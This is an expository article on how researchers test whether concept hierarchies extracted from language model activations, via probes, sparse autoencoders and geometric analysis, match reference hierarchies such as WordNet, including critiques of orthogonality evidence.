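# Testing whether semantic hierarchies found in language model activations match known hierarchies

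## What a hierarchy of meaning inside a language model is

A semantic hierarchy arranges concepts from general to specific. For example, animals are a kind of organism, birds are a kind of animal, and owls are a kind of bird. People have long compiled such hierarchies by hand, in biology and in dictionaries. In its basic training, a language model (the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT) learns to predict the next piece of a text and is not given a hierarchy to learn. Researchers have nonetheless found patterns inside these models that look like hierarchies, and have developed several methods intended to extract them. They can test such a method by comparing the hierarchy it finds with a reference hierarchy, whose structure is known in advance.

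Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that methods for finding concepts inside a model usually return a large unordered collection. Anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour must then find and adjust many entries. With a hierarchy, they could adjust a whole branch together, but if the hierarchy were incorrect, they would adjust the wrong entries.

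### Activations, directions and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, that vector has 2,048 entries. After the last layer the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Each token $y$ has its own unembedding vector $u_y$, and the final activation $h$ determines the probabilities:

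$$P(y \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{v} \exp(h \cdot u_v)}$$

A token gets a high probability when its unembedding vector has a large inner product with $h$. Unembedding vectors are fixed after training, whereas activations change with the text. A hierarchy among the unembedding vectors therefore does not prove that the activations in the middle layers have one.

Most methods for finding hierarchies rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, distinguish a weak version, on which this is true of some concepts, from a strong version, on which it is true of all of them. On the strong version an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

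$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on this input. The activation for "owl" might then contain an organism direction, an animal direction and a bird direction, added together. The evidence favours the weak version. Barez and colleagues cite a number of representations that no single direction describes well, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

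Another hypothesis, superposition, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is anything the model represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. A slight overlap between the bird and animal directions could therefore occur because birds are animals, or only because there isn't room for every direction to be perpendicular.

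Researchers use probes and interventions to find directions and check them. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations, such as activations labelled by whether they came from text about birds. A linear probe for a yes-or-no question learns one direction and a threshold. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the model is running, for instance by subtracting the bird direction and adding the fish direction, to see how this affects the output.

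Probes need labels, and so they find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned stock. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write its two steps as

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

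The encoder maps the activation $a$ to $f$, a list of activation strengths, one for each learned unit, called a latent. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its strength and sums the results. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2$ while keeping $f$ sparse. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input.

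A latent is an estimate of one of the model's features. SAE training uses no labels, as *TaxoSAE* (2026) notes, so someone has to match latents to concepts afterwards, and one concept may be spread over many latents. A standard SAE also doesn't link its latents into a hierarchy, so building one takes a further step, which introduces its own errors.

### What counts as a hierarchy

The example used from here on comes from Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. It has seven concepts and six edges, each edge running from a parent to a child:

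```
organism
├── plant
│   ├── flower
│   └── tree
└── animal
    ├── bird
    └── fish
```

(One of the concepts is the plant "tree", but elsewhere "tree" means the shape of the diagram.) Bird and fish are siblings, two edges apart, while bird and flower are four edges apart. The diagram has no edge from organism to bird because the path through animal already implies that relation.

A hierarchy of meaning is a generalisation hierarchy, in which whatever falls under a child concept also falls under its more general parent. Two formal definitions are in use. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) uses sets of tokens. If $\mathcal{Y}(w)$ is the set of tokens that have attribute $w$, then $z$ is subordinate to $w$ when $\mathcal{Y}(z) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}(w)$. For example, every token for a bird is also a token for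 an animal. Under the definition from Grandien and colleagues, when the child concept is present in an input, the parent typically is too. This definition suits SAEs because one can count how often a parent latent is active when its child is.

The two versions also define a node differently. Park and colleagues treat "bird" as a class, whose vector should capture what the tokens for particular birds have in common. Nava and Wyart mostly use the vector of the word "bird" itself. The two vectors can have the same place in the diagram but may not behave alike, so a test has to state which one it measures.

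"Is a kind of" is a different relation from "is part of". A robin is a kind of bird, so it inherits what is true of all birds, while a wing is part of a bird and does not. A test based on presence can hardly distinguish the two relations, because text about wings is often also about birds. Grandien and colleagues deliberately use a broad relation that places "tennis racket" under "tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, study organisms alongside locations, where Tokyo is part of Japan and Japan is part of Eastern Asia. Both choices are legitimate, but we can learn little about "is a kind of" in particular from a score averaged over such domains. An extracted edge that joins a part to its whole may also count as correct under one reference hierarchy and wrong under another.

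A hierarchy can be a tree, in which every concept except the root has exactly one parent. If we add "pet" beneath animal, and then "goldfish" beneath both fish and pet, goldfish has two parents and the hierarchy becomes a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Edges in a DAG still run from general to specific and never loop back, but a child may have several parents. WordNet, the hand-built English database that supplies many reference hierarchies, is a DAG. Distance is well defined in a tree because exactly one path connects any two nodes, whereas a DAG may have several. Researchers often avoid this problem by keeping only one parent for each concept. Nava and Wyart do this, as do Sakata and colleagues. A method that correctly finds a discarded parent would then be penalized for it.

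### Decodable, organised, used

The statement that a model "has" the organism hierarchy can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own kind of test.

| Claim | What it says about birds and fish | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple function of the activation for "owl" gives the answers "bird" and "animal" | Train a probe and score it on new examples, with shuffled labels as a control |
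| Organised | Activations for birds lie nearer to those for fish than to those for flowers | Compare distances, angles or clusters with the reference hierarchy |
| Used | Exchanging the bird part of an activation for a fish part changes the output to match | Intervene, with random directions of the same size as a control |

The evidence for decodability is good. Sakata and colleagues fitted linear maps from a child's activation to its parent's and used them to derive a direction for each parent concept. They predicted a child's parent by choosing the concept whose direction had the largest inner product with the child's activation. Across four models and five domains, this picked the right parent 74 to 84 per cent of the time on held-out parts of each hierarchy. When they shuffled the parent labels within each level, accuracy fell below 2 per cent, so the method does more than separate general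 concepts from specific ones. But they had first removed the relations that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice quiz, so the result covers only relations the models answered correctly.

Decodability is still a weak claim, because a probe can succeed by picking out a faint signal that later layers don't use. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats probing as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. This is roughly right for simple probes, but the bound is not strict, because a probe can be too simple to find information that is there.

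Organisation concerns which distinctions account for most of the variation in the vectors, and researchers can look for it without training a classifier. In Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors for the seven organism words, Nava and Wyart found that the second-strongest axis of variation separates plants from animals, and the next two separate bird from fish and flower from tree. They also found this pattern in word2vec, a much simpler technique whose vectors depend only on which words appear near each other in text. An organised geometry can therefore arise from word statistics, without any machinery in the model that is specific to hierarchies.

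The way activations are organised also doesn't show which distinctions matter most to the model. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one easy and one hard, and did both perfectly. The easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for about 5 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the main axes of variation would have missed half of what the network was doing. A language model could likewise rely on the difference between bird and fish while a simpler distinction, such as singular against plural, accounts for far more of the variation in its activations.

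Testing whether a model uses a hierarchy requires changing its activations and checking the effect on its output. Sakata and colleagues subtracted the direction for a concept's actual parent, added the direction for a different one, and counted a success when the model then gave the new parent the higher probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, this worked 56 per cent of the time, against 0.14 per cent for random directions of equal length. In Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, the same method identified the right parent for 80 per cent of organisms, but the interventions succeeded for only 12 per cent. The hierarchy could therefore be decoded from Qwen3 14B's activations, but the directions that revealed it had little effect on the output. The model may still use the hierarchy through other directions, or it may hold the same information in several places, so that changing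 one copy has little effect.

Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes can't easily decode information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, reports that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the object positions, but swapping had no effect on the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe for true and false statements and found that the features best aligned with it need not be the ones driving the model's behaviour.

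Part of the confusion arises because two papers can both say that a model represents a hierarchy but define "represents" differently. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out criteria proposed by Harding in 2023, under which a pattern of activations represents something only if it carries the information and the system uses that information for its task. Park and colleagues also require use. For them, a direction represents "animal" only if adding it makes output about animals more likely without changing the balance between, say, birds and fish. Other authors require only that a probe can find the concept.

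### Why the right answer is hard to come by

All of these tests need something to compare against, but nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, let alone the edges between them. SAEs do not provide such a list. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents. Where feature directions overlap heavily, several different decompositions can fit the same activations, and low reconstruction error cannot show which of them, if any, matches the model's true features.

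One option is to compare the extracted hierarchy with one that people have compiled, but the model's own hierarchy may be different. A model trained on many recipes might represent fish as closer to food than to birds, and some of its concepts may have no human name. A low agreement score alone therefore can't show whether the method failed or correctly recovered a hierarchy that differs from the human one.

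The other way is to generate artificial activations from chosen directions, letting the bird feature fire only where the animal feature does. Every edge in the hierarchy is then known, so any mismatch is a real error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a real model. However, the data follow the designer's assumptions, including the linear representation hypothesis, and a real model may not.

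Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented a three-level hierarchy of eight entities with nonsense names and properties, and mixed sentences about them into the continued training of real models. The sentences never stated the categories, which were implicit in the properties that entities shared. Clustering the activations did not recover the hierarchy before this training, but afterwards it did, perfectly in a model of a billion parameters and almost perfectly in a smaller one. The outputs also reflected the hierarchy. After training on a new property of one entity, a model gave that property a higher probability for the entity's sibling than it gave to properties from other branches. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties.

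Here the model is real and the hierarchy is known to be in the training data, but how fully the model learns it remains an open question in each case. With the same amount of data, larger models generalised along the invented hierarchy less than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorised the individual facts instead. The generalisation also faded once the invented sentences stopped appearing in training.

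## Choosing a known hierarchy and fitting it to the model

Training a model on an invented hierarchy, as Sobotka and colleagues did, is slow and expensive, so most tests use a hierarchy that people have already compiled. Researchers have to prune and reshape any such hierarchy to fit the language model before testing. WordNet, for example, has thousands of technical terms that a model splits into several tokens. Each decision about what to change can raise or lower the final score.

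### The available references

WordNet is the usual choice. Its nodes are synsets, which are sets of words that share a meaning. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (Georgiev and Georgiev, 2025) counts 82,192 noun meanings in WordNet 3.1 and 84,505 links between them. A tree of that size would have 82,191 links, so roughly 2,300 links give some meaning an extra parent. As a result, the shortest path from "workspace" to "yellow" has 12 steps, while the path through their lowest common ancestor has 14. Many words also have several meanings. For example, "horse" can be an animal, a chess knight or a sawhorse.

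The other reference hierarchies are mostly smaller. The node counts below for organisms, locations, persons, organisations and research topics come from the five data sets that Sakata and colleagues assembled, and exclude the root.

| Reference | Relation of child to parent | Nodes at each level, from the top | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet nouns | is a kind of | 82,192 meanings at very uneven depths | several senses per word, multiple parents, rare intermediate nodes |
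| Biological taxonomy | is a kind of | 6; 87; 461 | formal middle ranks that people seldom mention |
| Geographic containment | is part of | 5; 22; 263; 27,971 | almost every node is at the bottom |
| Persons (Wikidata) | is an instance of, then is a kind of | 6; 35; 224 | many people have several occupations |
| Organisations (Wikidata) | is an instance of, then is a kind of | 6; 21; 235 | company categories overlap |
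| Research topics (OpenAlex) | is a subject within | 4; 25; 219; 4,464 | many topics belong to several fields |
| ImageNet classes | is a kind of | 1,000 classes at the ends of WordNet branches | WordNet's faults, and few usable nodes at some depths |

The person and organisation hierarchies mix two relations. Babe Ruth is an instance of a baseball player, while "baseball player" is a kind of athlete. Wikidata, a public database of facts, also has some categories that exist only for classification and are not used in ordinary speech. To avoid these, Sakata and colleagues asked GPT-5 to propose entries and kept the ones that exist in Wikidata. The resulting hierarchies are more natural, but they partly reflect what is typical of one language model's output, so they are a less independent standard for testing another.

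Sakata and colleagues' organism data are not fully independent of WordNet, because they took the data from Park and colleagues and rearranged them into the ranks of biological taxonomy. Their research topics come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. One version of their prompts joins each topic to its parent with "is a", although information systems, for example, is a part of computer science and not a kind of it.

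ImageNet sorts photographs into classes, and WordNet supplies their ancestors, the broader categories above them. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) studies models that handle both images and text. It uses only ancestors with between 5 and 500 classes beneath them. This left one ancestor at depth 1, 27 at depth 7 and 6 at depth 13, so any score for depth 1 rests on a single concept.

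Scores against different references are not directly comparable, because the score expected by chance depends on the shape of the hierarchy. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) therefore gives each hierarchy its own shuffled control. The paper tests CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in one space of vectors, and counts how often the vectors break a geometric condition for a hierarchy. On ImageNet, trained CLIP broke the condition in 3 per cent of cases with the real hierarchy and 33 per cent with the shuffled one. An untrained network broke it in 28 per cent of cases with the real hierarchy and 57 per cent with the shuffled one. The chance level thus depends on the model as well as the hierarchy, so a test needs a shuffled control for every combination of model and reference.

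### Words, senses and missing nodes

Nava and Wyart needed one vector per concept, so they began by keeping only nouns that are a single token in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. This left 17,566 words. They then had to decide which meaning each word stood for, and scored every pairing of a word $\ell$ with a meaning $s$:

$$\text{monosemy}(\ell, s) = \frac{\text{count}(\ell, s)}{\sum_{s'} \text{count}(\ell, s')}$$

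Here $\text{count}(\ell, s)$ is WordNet's tally of how often the word has that meaning. A score of 1 means that every counted use of the word has that meaning. For each meaning, they kept the word with the highest score and dropped meanings for which no word clearly scored highest. That left 11,735 word-meaning pairs, covering about a seventh of the noun meanings in WordNet.

This procedure determines where "horse" belongs in the diagram, but it doesn't change the vector. A token has one unembedding vector for all its meanings, so the vector for "horse" may still partly represent the chess knight. Tests on activations can reduce this problem, because a sentence such as "the horse ate some hay" makes it clear that the horse is an animal. But if the sentence mentions the parent, a probe could pick up "animal" from the context.

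Keeping only single-token terms also excludes most names of people and places. Sakata and colleagues wanted to include them, so for a child such as "Babe Ruth" they used the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole name. For the parent, they averaged the activations over all its tokens. To compare the model's probabilities for two parents, they used the probability of each name's least likely token. This is reasonable, but it puts longer names at some disadvantage because each extra token is another chance of a low probability.

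Park and colleagues needed many words to estimate the vector of a single concept, so they collected every word beneath a synset and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the synset if at least 50 of the results were in Gemma's vocabulary. The 593 noun and 364 verb synsets that passed are mostly broad, because a narrow concept such as "owl" has too few words beneath it. We therefore can't learn much from this sort of test about the lowest levels of the hierarchy.

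Nava and Wyart next turned WordNet's graph into a tree. When a meaning had several parents, they kept the one that placed it furthest from the root, breaking ties alphabetically. Goldfish, whose parents fish and pet are at the same depth, would stay under fish only because "f" comes before "p".

Their last step was contraction. Many nodes in the tree had no eligible word, so they removed these nodes and attached whatever lay beneath them to the nearest remaining ancestor. The direct edge from animal to bird in the organism example is a result of this:

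```
WordNet:      animal → chordate → vertebrate → bird
Contracted:   animal → bird
```

Contraction is hard to avoid, since a node can't be tested without a vector. But it shortens some branches more than others. Fish and bird are three edges apart in WordNet, where fish lies beneath "aquatic vertebrate", and two edges apart after contraction. A branch made up of everyday words would hardly change. Nava and Wyart compared the original and contracted distances and found that words co-occur less often at greater distances under both, so contraction did not create that trend. They also needed subtrees in which every parent has exactly two children, and in the contracted tree they could find enough of them only down to three levels below the root.

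### Balancing the levels

General and specific words differ in frequency. "Animal" is far more common than "heron", so a probe that has to tell parents from children might succeed by detecting frequency. One remedy is to draw the words at each level from the same frequency range, though this is often impossible near the root, where there are few words to choose from. Another is to shuffle labels only within a level, as Sakata and colleagues did in their control. Any frequency difference between levels is then present in both the real and the shuffled data, so it can't explain the gap between their scores. A probe might also detect length, since specific names tend to be longer. In one test, Kim and colleagues removed the statistical effect of length, in both tokens and characters, before comparing general with specific concepts.

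The number of nodes at each level also affects the average score. In the location hierarchy, 99 per cent of the nodes are at the bottom, so a plain average over nodes would mostly measure whether the method can match a place to its country. Sakata and colleagues averaged over levels instead, which gives the 22 world regions as much weight as the 27,971 places at the bottom. A few errors among the regions can then shift the result noticeably. It is best to report each level separately, with its number of examples and chance score, because choosing among a handful of continents is much easier than choosing among dozens of countries.

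### Filtering to what the model already knows

Sakata and colleagues used a quiz to filter out relations the model may not have learned. The model saw five worked examples and then had to pick the parent of a new item from five options. They dropped the relations it got wrong because, if a model never learned that the city of Leping is in China, failing to find this in its activations isn't a flaw in the method. After this filtering, a failure is more informative because missing knowledge is a less likely explanation.

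This filtering also changes the sample greatly. For Llama 3.1 8B, 90 per cent of the places at the bottom of the location hierarchy passed, but only 44 per cent of the research topics. The middle of a hierarchy can lose the largest share of its nodes. Among organisms, 389 of the 461 nodes at the lowest level passed, but only 48 of the 87 groups above them, which include formal ranks such as Cetacea (whales and dolphins).

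The filter pushes the score upwards. If $q$ is the share of relations that pass, $a$ the method's accuracy on these and $b$ its accuracy on the rest, then its accuracy on the whole hierarchy is

$$A = qa + (1 - q)b.$$

A filtered test measures accuracy only on the relations that pass the quiz. Suppose that 44 per cent of relations pass, and that a method finds the right parent for 80 per cent of these but for only 30 per cent of the others. The reported accuracy is 80 per cent, while the accuracy on the whole hierarchy is 52 per cent. We should expect accuracy to be higher on the relations that pass, particularly because Sakata and colleagues used the same prompt format for the quiz and for the experiments. If a model has already answered a prompt with the right parent, the information behind that answer must have been somewhere in its activations.

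Some relations pass by luck, and these lower the score. Random guessing among five options would be right 20 per cent of the time. Only 29 per cent of research topics passed for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the four models, so many of those passes may have been guesses.

Filtering also leaves each model with a different test set. When Sakata and colleagues compared models across domains, they used only the relations that all four models had answered correctly. This is fair to the models, but it removes the relations the weakest model got wrong, so the comparison covers the easiest part of the hierarchy. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by also publishing the unfiltered score.

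### Holding out whole branches

Suppose a probe is trained on Osaka and Kyoto with the label "Japan" and then tested on Tokyo. It can succeed because the three cities have similar activations, without learning how children relate to parents in general. Splitting the data by word allows this because it puts siblings in both the training and test sets.

Park and colleagues split each concept's words, using 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. This is defensible because they wanted to know whether a direction estimated from some birds also fits other birds. But their word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so "dog" may be in the training set and "Dogs" in the test set unless these forms were kept together. The lists are also nested, because every word under "bird" is also under "animal". When they drew the 70 per cent separately for each concept, a word held out for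 "bird" had a 70 per cent chance of being a training word for "animal".

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained a small neural probe on BERT, an older language model from Google, to decide whether one word named a kind of another. They tested the probe on 576 word pairs from WordNet and concluded that probe scores can be inflated and that BERT's vectors do not reflect the relation consistently.

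Sakata and colleagues held out whole branches of the hierarchy. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa, so a method could not place Tokyo by comparing it with Osaka. Many ordinary classifiers can't be tested this way because they can only choose among labels they have seen, so the researchers had to train one baseline, a linear classifier, on part of the test data. Their own linear maps carry over to new branches, but finding a direction for Japan still requires pairs such as Tokyo and Japan. The test therefore used some labels from Asia, even though the maps were not trained on it, and those pairs should be kept separate from the ones used for scoring.

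Each of the five hierarchies has only four to six branches at the top, so a result for locations depends on two continents, even if they contain thousands of cities. Sakata and colleagues repeated their runs with different training examples, but the spread between those runs doesn't show how the result would change if Europe were held out instead. Rotating the held-out branches would show this with little extra work. In a graph with multiple parents, the researcher also has to remove any node that lies in both a training branch and a test branch.

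### What a mismatch means

Sakata and colleagues report an error in which their method correctly placed the dolphin under Cetacea but then placed Cetacea under fish. Llama 3.1 8B had presumably chosen "mammal" in the quiz used to filter the data, so the error may have less to do with what the model knows than with the method, whose direction for fish may partly capture living in the sea. Asking the model the same question in several other ways would help to decide. If it keeps answering "fish", it doesn't know that dolphins are mammals, and if it reliably answers "mammal", the method is the more likely cause.

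The method placed Leping in India at one level and in Eastern Asia at the next. India is not in Eastern Asia, so the two answers can't both come from a coherent hierarchy, even one that differs from ours. We can detect this error without knowing where Leping is, by checking whether the levels agree.

Some mismatches come from questionable choices in the reference. The method's placement of the New York Times Company among consumer goods companies counted as an error, but that judgment is debatable because the company sells newspapers. Its placement of "Information Retrieval and Search Behavior" under the social sciences at the top level also counted as an error, although how people search for information is partly a question for social science. Having people judge a sample of the mismatches, without knowing which answer came from the reference, would give a rough estimate of how many are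 like this.

It also helps to compare the model's tree with a second known hierarchy, because the result can depend a good deal on which one is used. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) extracted trees from 13 models that handle images and text, and compared them with three general catalogues of concepts, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have trees that matched these human catalogues less well, so a poor match does not prove that a model is poor. The correlation between accuracy and match was about −0.45 with SUMO but only about −0.21 with OpenCyc.

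Some errors in their trees come from the method used to build them. The clustering joins two groups at a time, so every parent has exactly two children. Where a parent in the reference has six children, the method has to add nodes that match nothing in the reference. A separate step then names each node after the closest concept in a list. In one tree built from image vectors, bird and deer were grouped under the name "avifaunal", which means relating to birds. The name is wrong for deer, but the grouping may still reflect something real, perhaps that both tend to be photographed outdoors. A score that combines the grouping and the name would not separate the wrong name from a grouping that may be reasonable.

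Mismatches are hardest to judge when the model may have a coherent organisation that people didn't think to write down. For example, a model might group billiards with swimming pools because people call both "pool". No standard taxonomy has this category, so the grouping would count as an error, even though it follows a real pattern in English. To find out whether the grouping affects how the model generalises, researchers could repeat the test that Sobotka and colleagues ran on their invented siblings. They would train the model on a new fact about billiards and check whether it becomes more likely to apply that fact to swimming pools than to tennis courts. If it doesn't, the model probably links the two concepts by little more than the shared word.

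## Testing whether parent and child directions have the predicted geometry

A reference hierarchy supplies pairs of parents and children, but a test also needs a prediction of how their vectors should be related. Park and colleagues derived one from the way a model turns vectors into probabilities. If $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bird}}$ are the vectors for two concepts, then

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

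The bird vector should equal the animal vector plus a perpendicular part that sets birds apart from other animals. To check this, a researcher subtracts the parent's vector from the child's and computes the cosine of the angle between that difference and the parent's vector. The cosine should be zero. But meaningless categories can also produce a cosine of zero, so interpreting the result depends heavily on the controls.

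### Why the angle should be a right angle

The angle between two vectors depends on the choice of inner product, and a model's behaviour doesn't determine that choice. The model's output probabilities depend only on the products $h \cdot u_y$ of its final activations $h$ and unembedding vectors $u_y$. If we doubled the first entry of every unembedding vector and halved the first entry of every final activation, all the probabilities would stay the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors would change.

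Park and colleagues choose the inner product that makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

$$g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}(u_y - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. The whitened vectors have equal variance in every direction, and their ordinary dot product is the chosen inner product. The final activation $h$ must be transformed the opposite way, $\ell = \Sigma^{1/2}h$, to keep the probabilities the same. The procedure works only for the last layer, so directions in intermediate layers need a different test.

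The derivation starts from their requirement that adding the animal vector must not change the balance between one animal and another. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of "owl" and "trout" changes by $\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (g(\text{owl}) - g(\text{trout}))$, so this product has to be zero. Every animal token must therefore have the same inner product with the animal vector. By the same argument, all other tokens must share a lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of the vector so that, for any concept $w$ with token set $\mathcal{Y}(w)$,

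$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} \|\ell_w\|^2 & \text{if } y \in \mathcal{Y}(w) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every bird token is also an animal token, so its vector has an inner product of $\|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2$ with the animal vector. Suppose for simplicity that the bird vector is the mean of the bird tokens' vectors. Then $\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot \ell_{\text{bird}}$ also equals $\|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2$, so $\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$ and the difference is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove this without assuming that the bird vector is a mean. In their proof, $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$ represents the contrast between birds and other animals. Adding the animal vector must not affect this contrast, so the difference has to be perpendicular to the animal vector.

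A cosine near zero means that birds score about as high on the animal direction as animals do on average. The theory makes the same prediction for every ancestor, so the organism vector should also be perpendicular to the difference between bird and organism. The test therefore can't distinguish a parent from a grandparent or reveal that a level is missing from the hierarchy.

The animal vector should also be perpendicular to the difference between two of its children, such as bird and mammal. Successive steps down the hierarchy, such as organism to animal and animal to bird, should be perpendicular to each other. The vectors of sibling concepts should form the corners of a polytope, a triangle for three siblings and a tetrahedron for four.

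### The estimator and the results

To estimate a concept vector, Park and colleagues use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding directions that separate groups. If $m_w$ and $C_w$ are the mean and covariance of the whitened vectors for the tokens in $\mathcal{Y}(w)$, the estimate is

$$\tilde{g}_w = \frac{C_w^{\dagger} m_w}{\|C_w^{\dagger} m_w\|}, \qquad \ell_w = (\tilde{g}_w \cdot m_w)\,\tilde{g}_w,$$

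where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. The formula favours directions on which the concept's tokens score high and differ little from one another. Some concepts have only about 50 tokens, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so the authors pull the estimate towards a simpler matrix. They also tried using $m_w$ alone, but the scores of tokens within a concept were then more scattered.

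They ran the tests on their 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma 2B and repeated the noun tests in Llama 3 8B. When WordNet gave a concept several parents, they used only one, and when a parent had a single child, they merged the two.

In the first test, they fitted each vector to 70 per cent of the concept's tokens and scored the other 30 per cent by $g(y) \cdot \ell_w / \|\ell_w\|^2$. In theory, tokens that belong to the concept should score 1 and all others 0. Held-out tokens scored close to 1 on average, and random tokens close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out tokens also fell to about 0. A vector fitted to some bird names therefore also works for others, and this depends on which vector belongs to which word.

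For most nouns, the parent's vector was nearly at right angles to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's, with a cosine close to zero. Results were similar for verbs and for Llama 3.

The authors also added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to activations. This raised the log odds of an animal token against a plant token by 5.13 on average, while the log odds of a reptile against a mammal changed by only −0.06. These figures measure the same geometry in different units, so they aren't separate evidence about the model's behaviour. In the last layer, the change in log odds is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between the two tokens' vectors, and it is the same for every text. The authors had also fitted the animal and plant vectors to all the tokens, including the ones they scored.

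Another reason the small change for reptiles and mammals is weak evidence is that adding a vector unrelated to animals would probably have affected them in much the same way. The change is an average over many pairs of tokens, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so along any fixed unit direction, the difference between two random tokens has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

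### The objection that nonsense categories pass too

In 2024 several critics repeated the analysis on five made-up categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated things. These categories should have failed the test, but their plots showed the same right angles and polytopes as the plots for animals. The critics found the same shapes again when they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. Because random vectors contain no learned information, they argued that the geometry was no evidence that Gemma had learned that birds are animals.

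Their explanation begins with the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Almost any two unrelated vectors are therefore nearly perpendicular. Whitening also pushes token vectors toward being perpendicular, because it spreads the vocabulary evenly over all directions. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it would make every pair of token vectors perpendicular, apart from a small effect of subtracting the mean. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, so whitening can only do this approximately.

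The critics illustrated the problem with an invented language of six tokens, $a$ to $f$, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. They declared $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be "bleggs" and $d$, $e$ and $f$ to be "rubes". They then divided the bleggs into a "lant" ($a$), a "nant" ($b$) and a "blip" ($c$):

```
blegg              rube
├── lant: a        (d, e, f)
├── nant: b
└── blip: c
```

If each concept vector is the mean of its tokens, the blegg vector is $(a+b+c)/3$ and the lant vector is $a$. The test then gives

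$$\text{blegg} \cdot (\text{lant} - \text{blegg}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

The first $\tfrac{1}{3}$ comes from the single token that blegg and lant share. The second is the squared length of the blegg vector, $3 \times \tfrac{1}{9}$. The prediction holds exactly, although the categories are meaningless. The difference between lant and nant is also perpendicular to blegg, since their dot product is $\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$.

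The critics originally wrote the blegg vector as the sum $a+b+c$, which makes the first product $1 - 3 = -2$, so the example fails. The mean is the right choice because it satisfies Park and colleagues' rule for setting a vector's length. Each blegg token has an inner product of $\tfrac{1}{3}$ with the blegg vector, which equals that vector's squared length.

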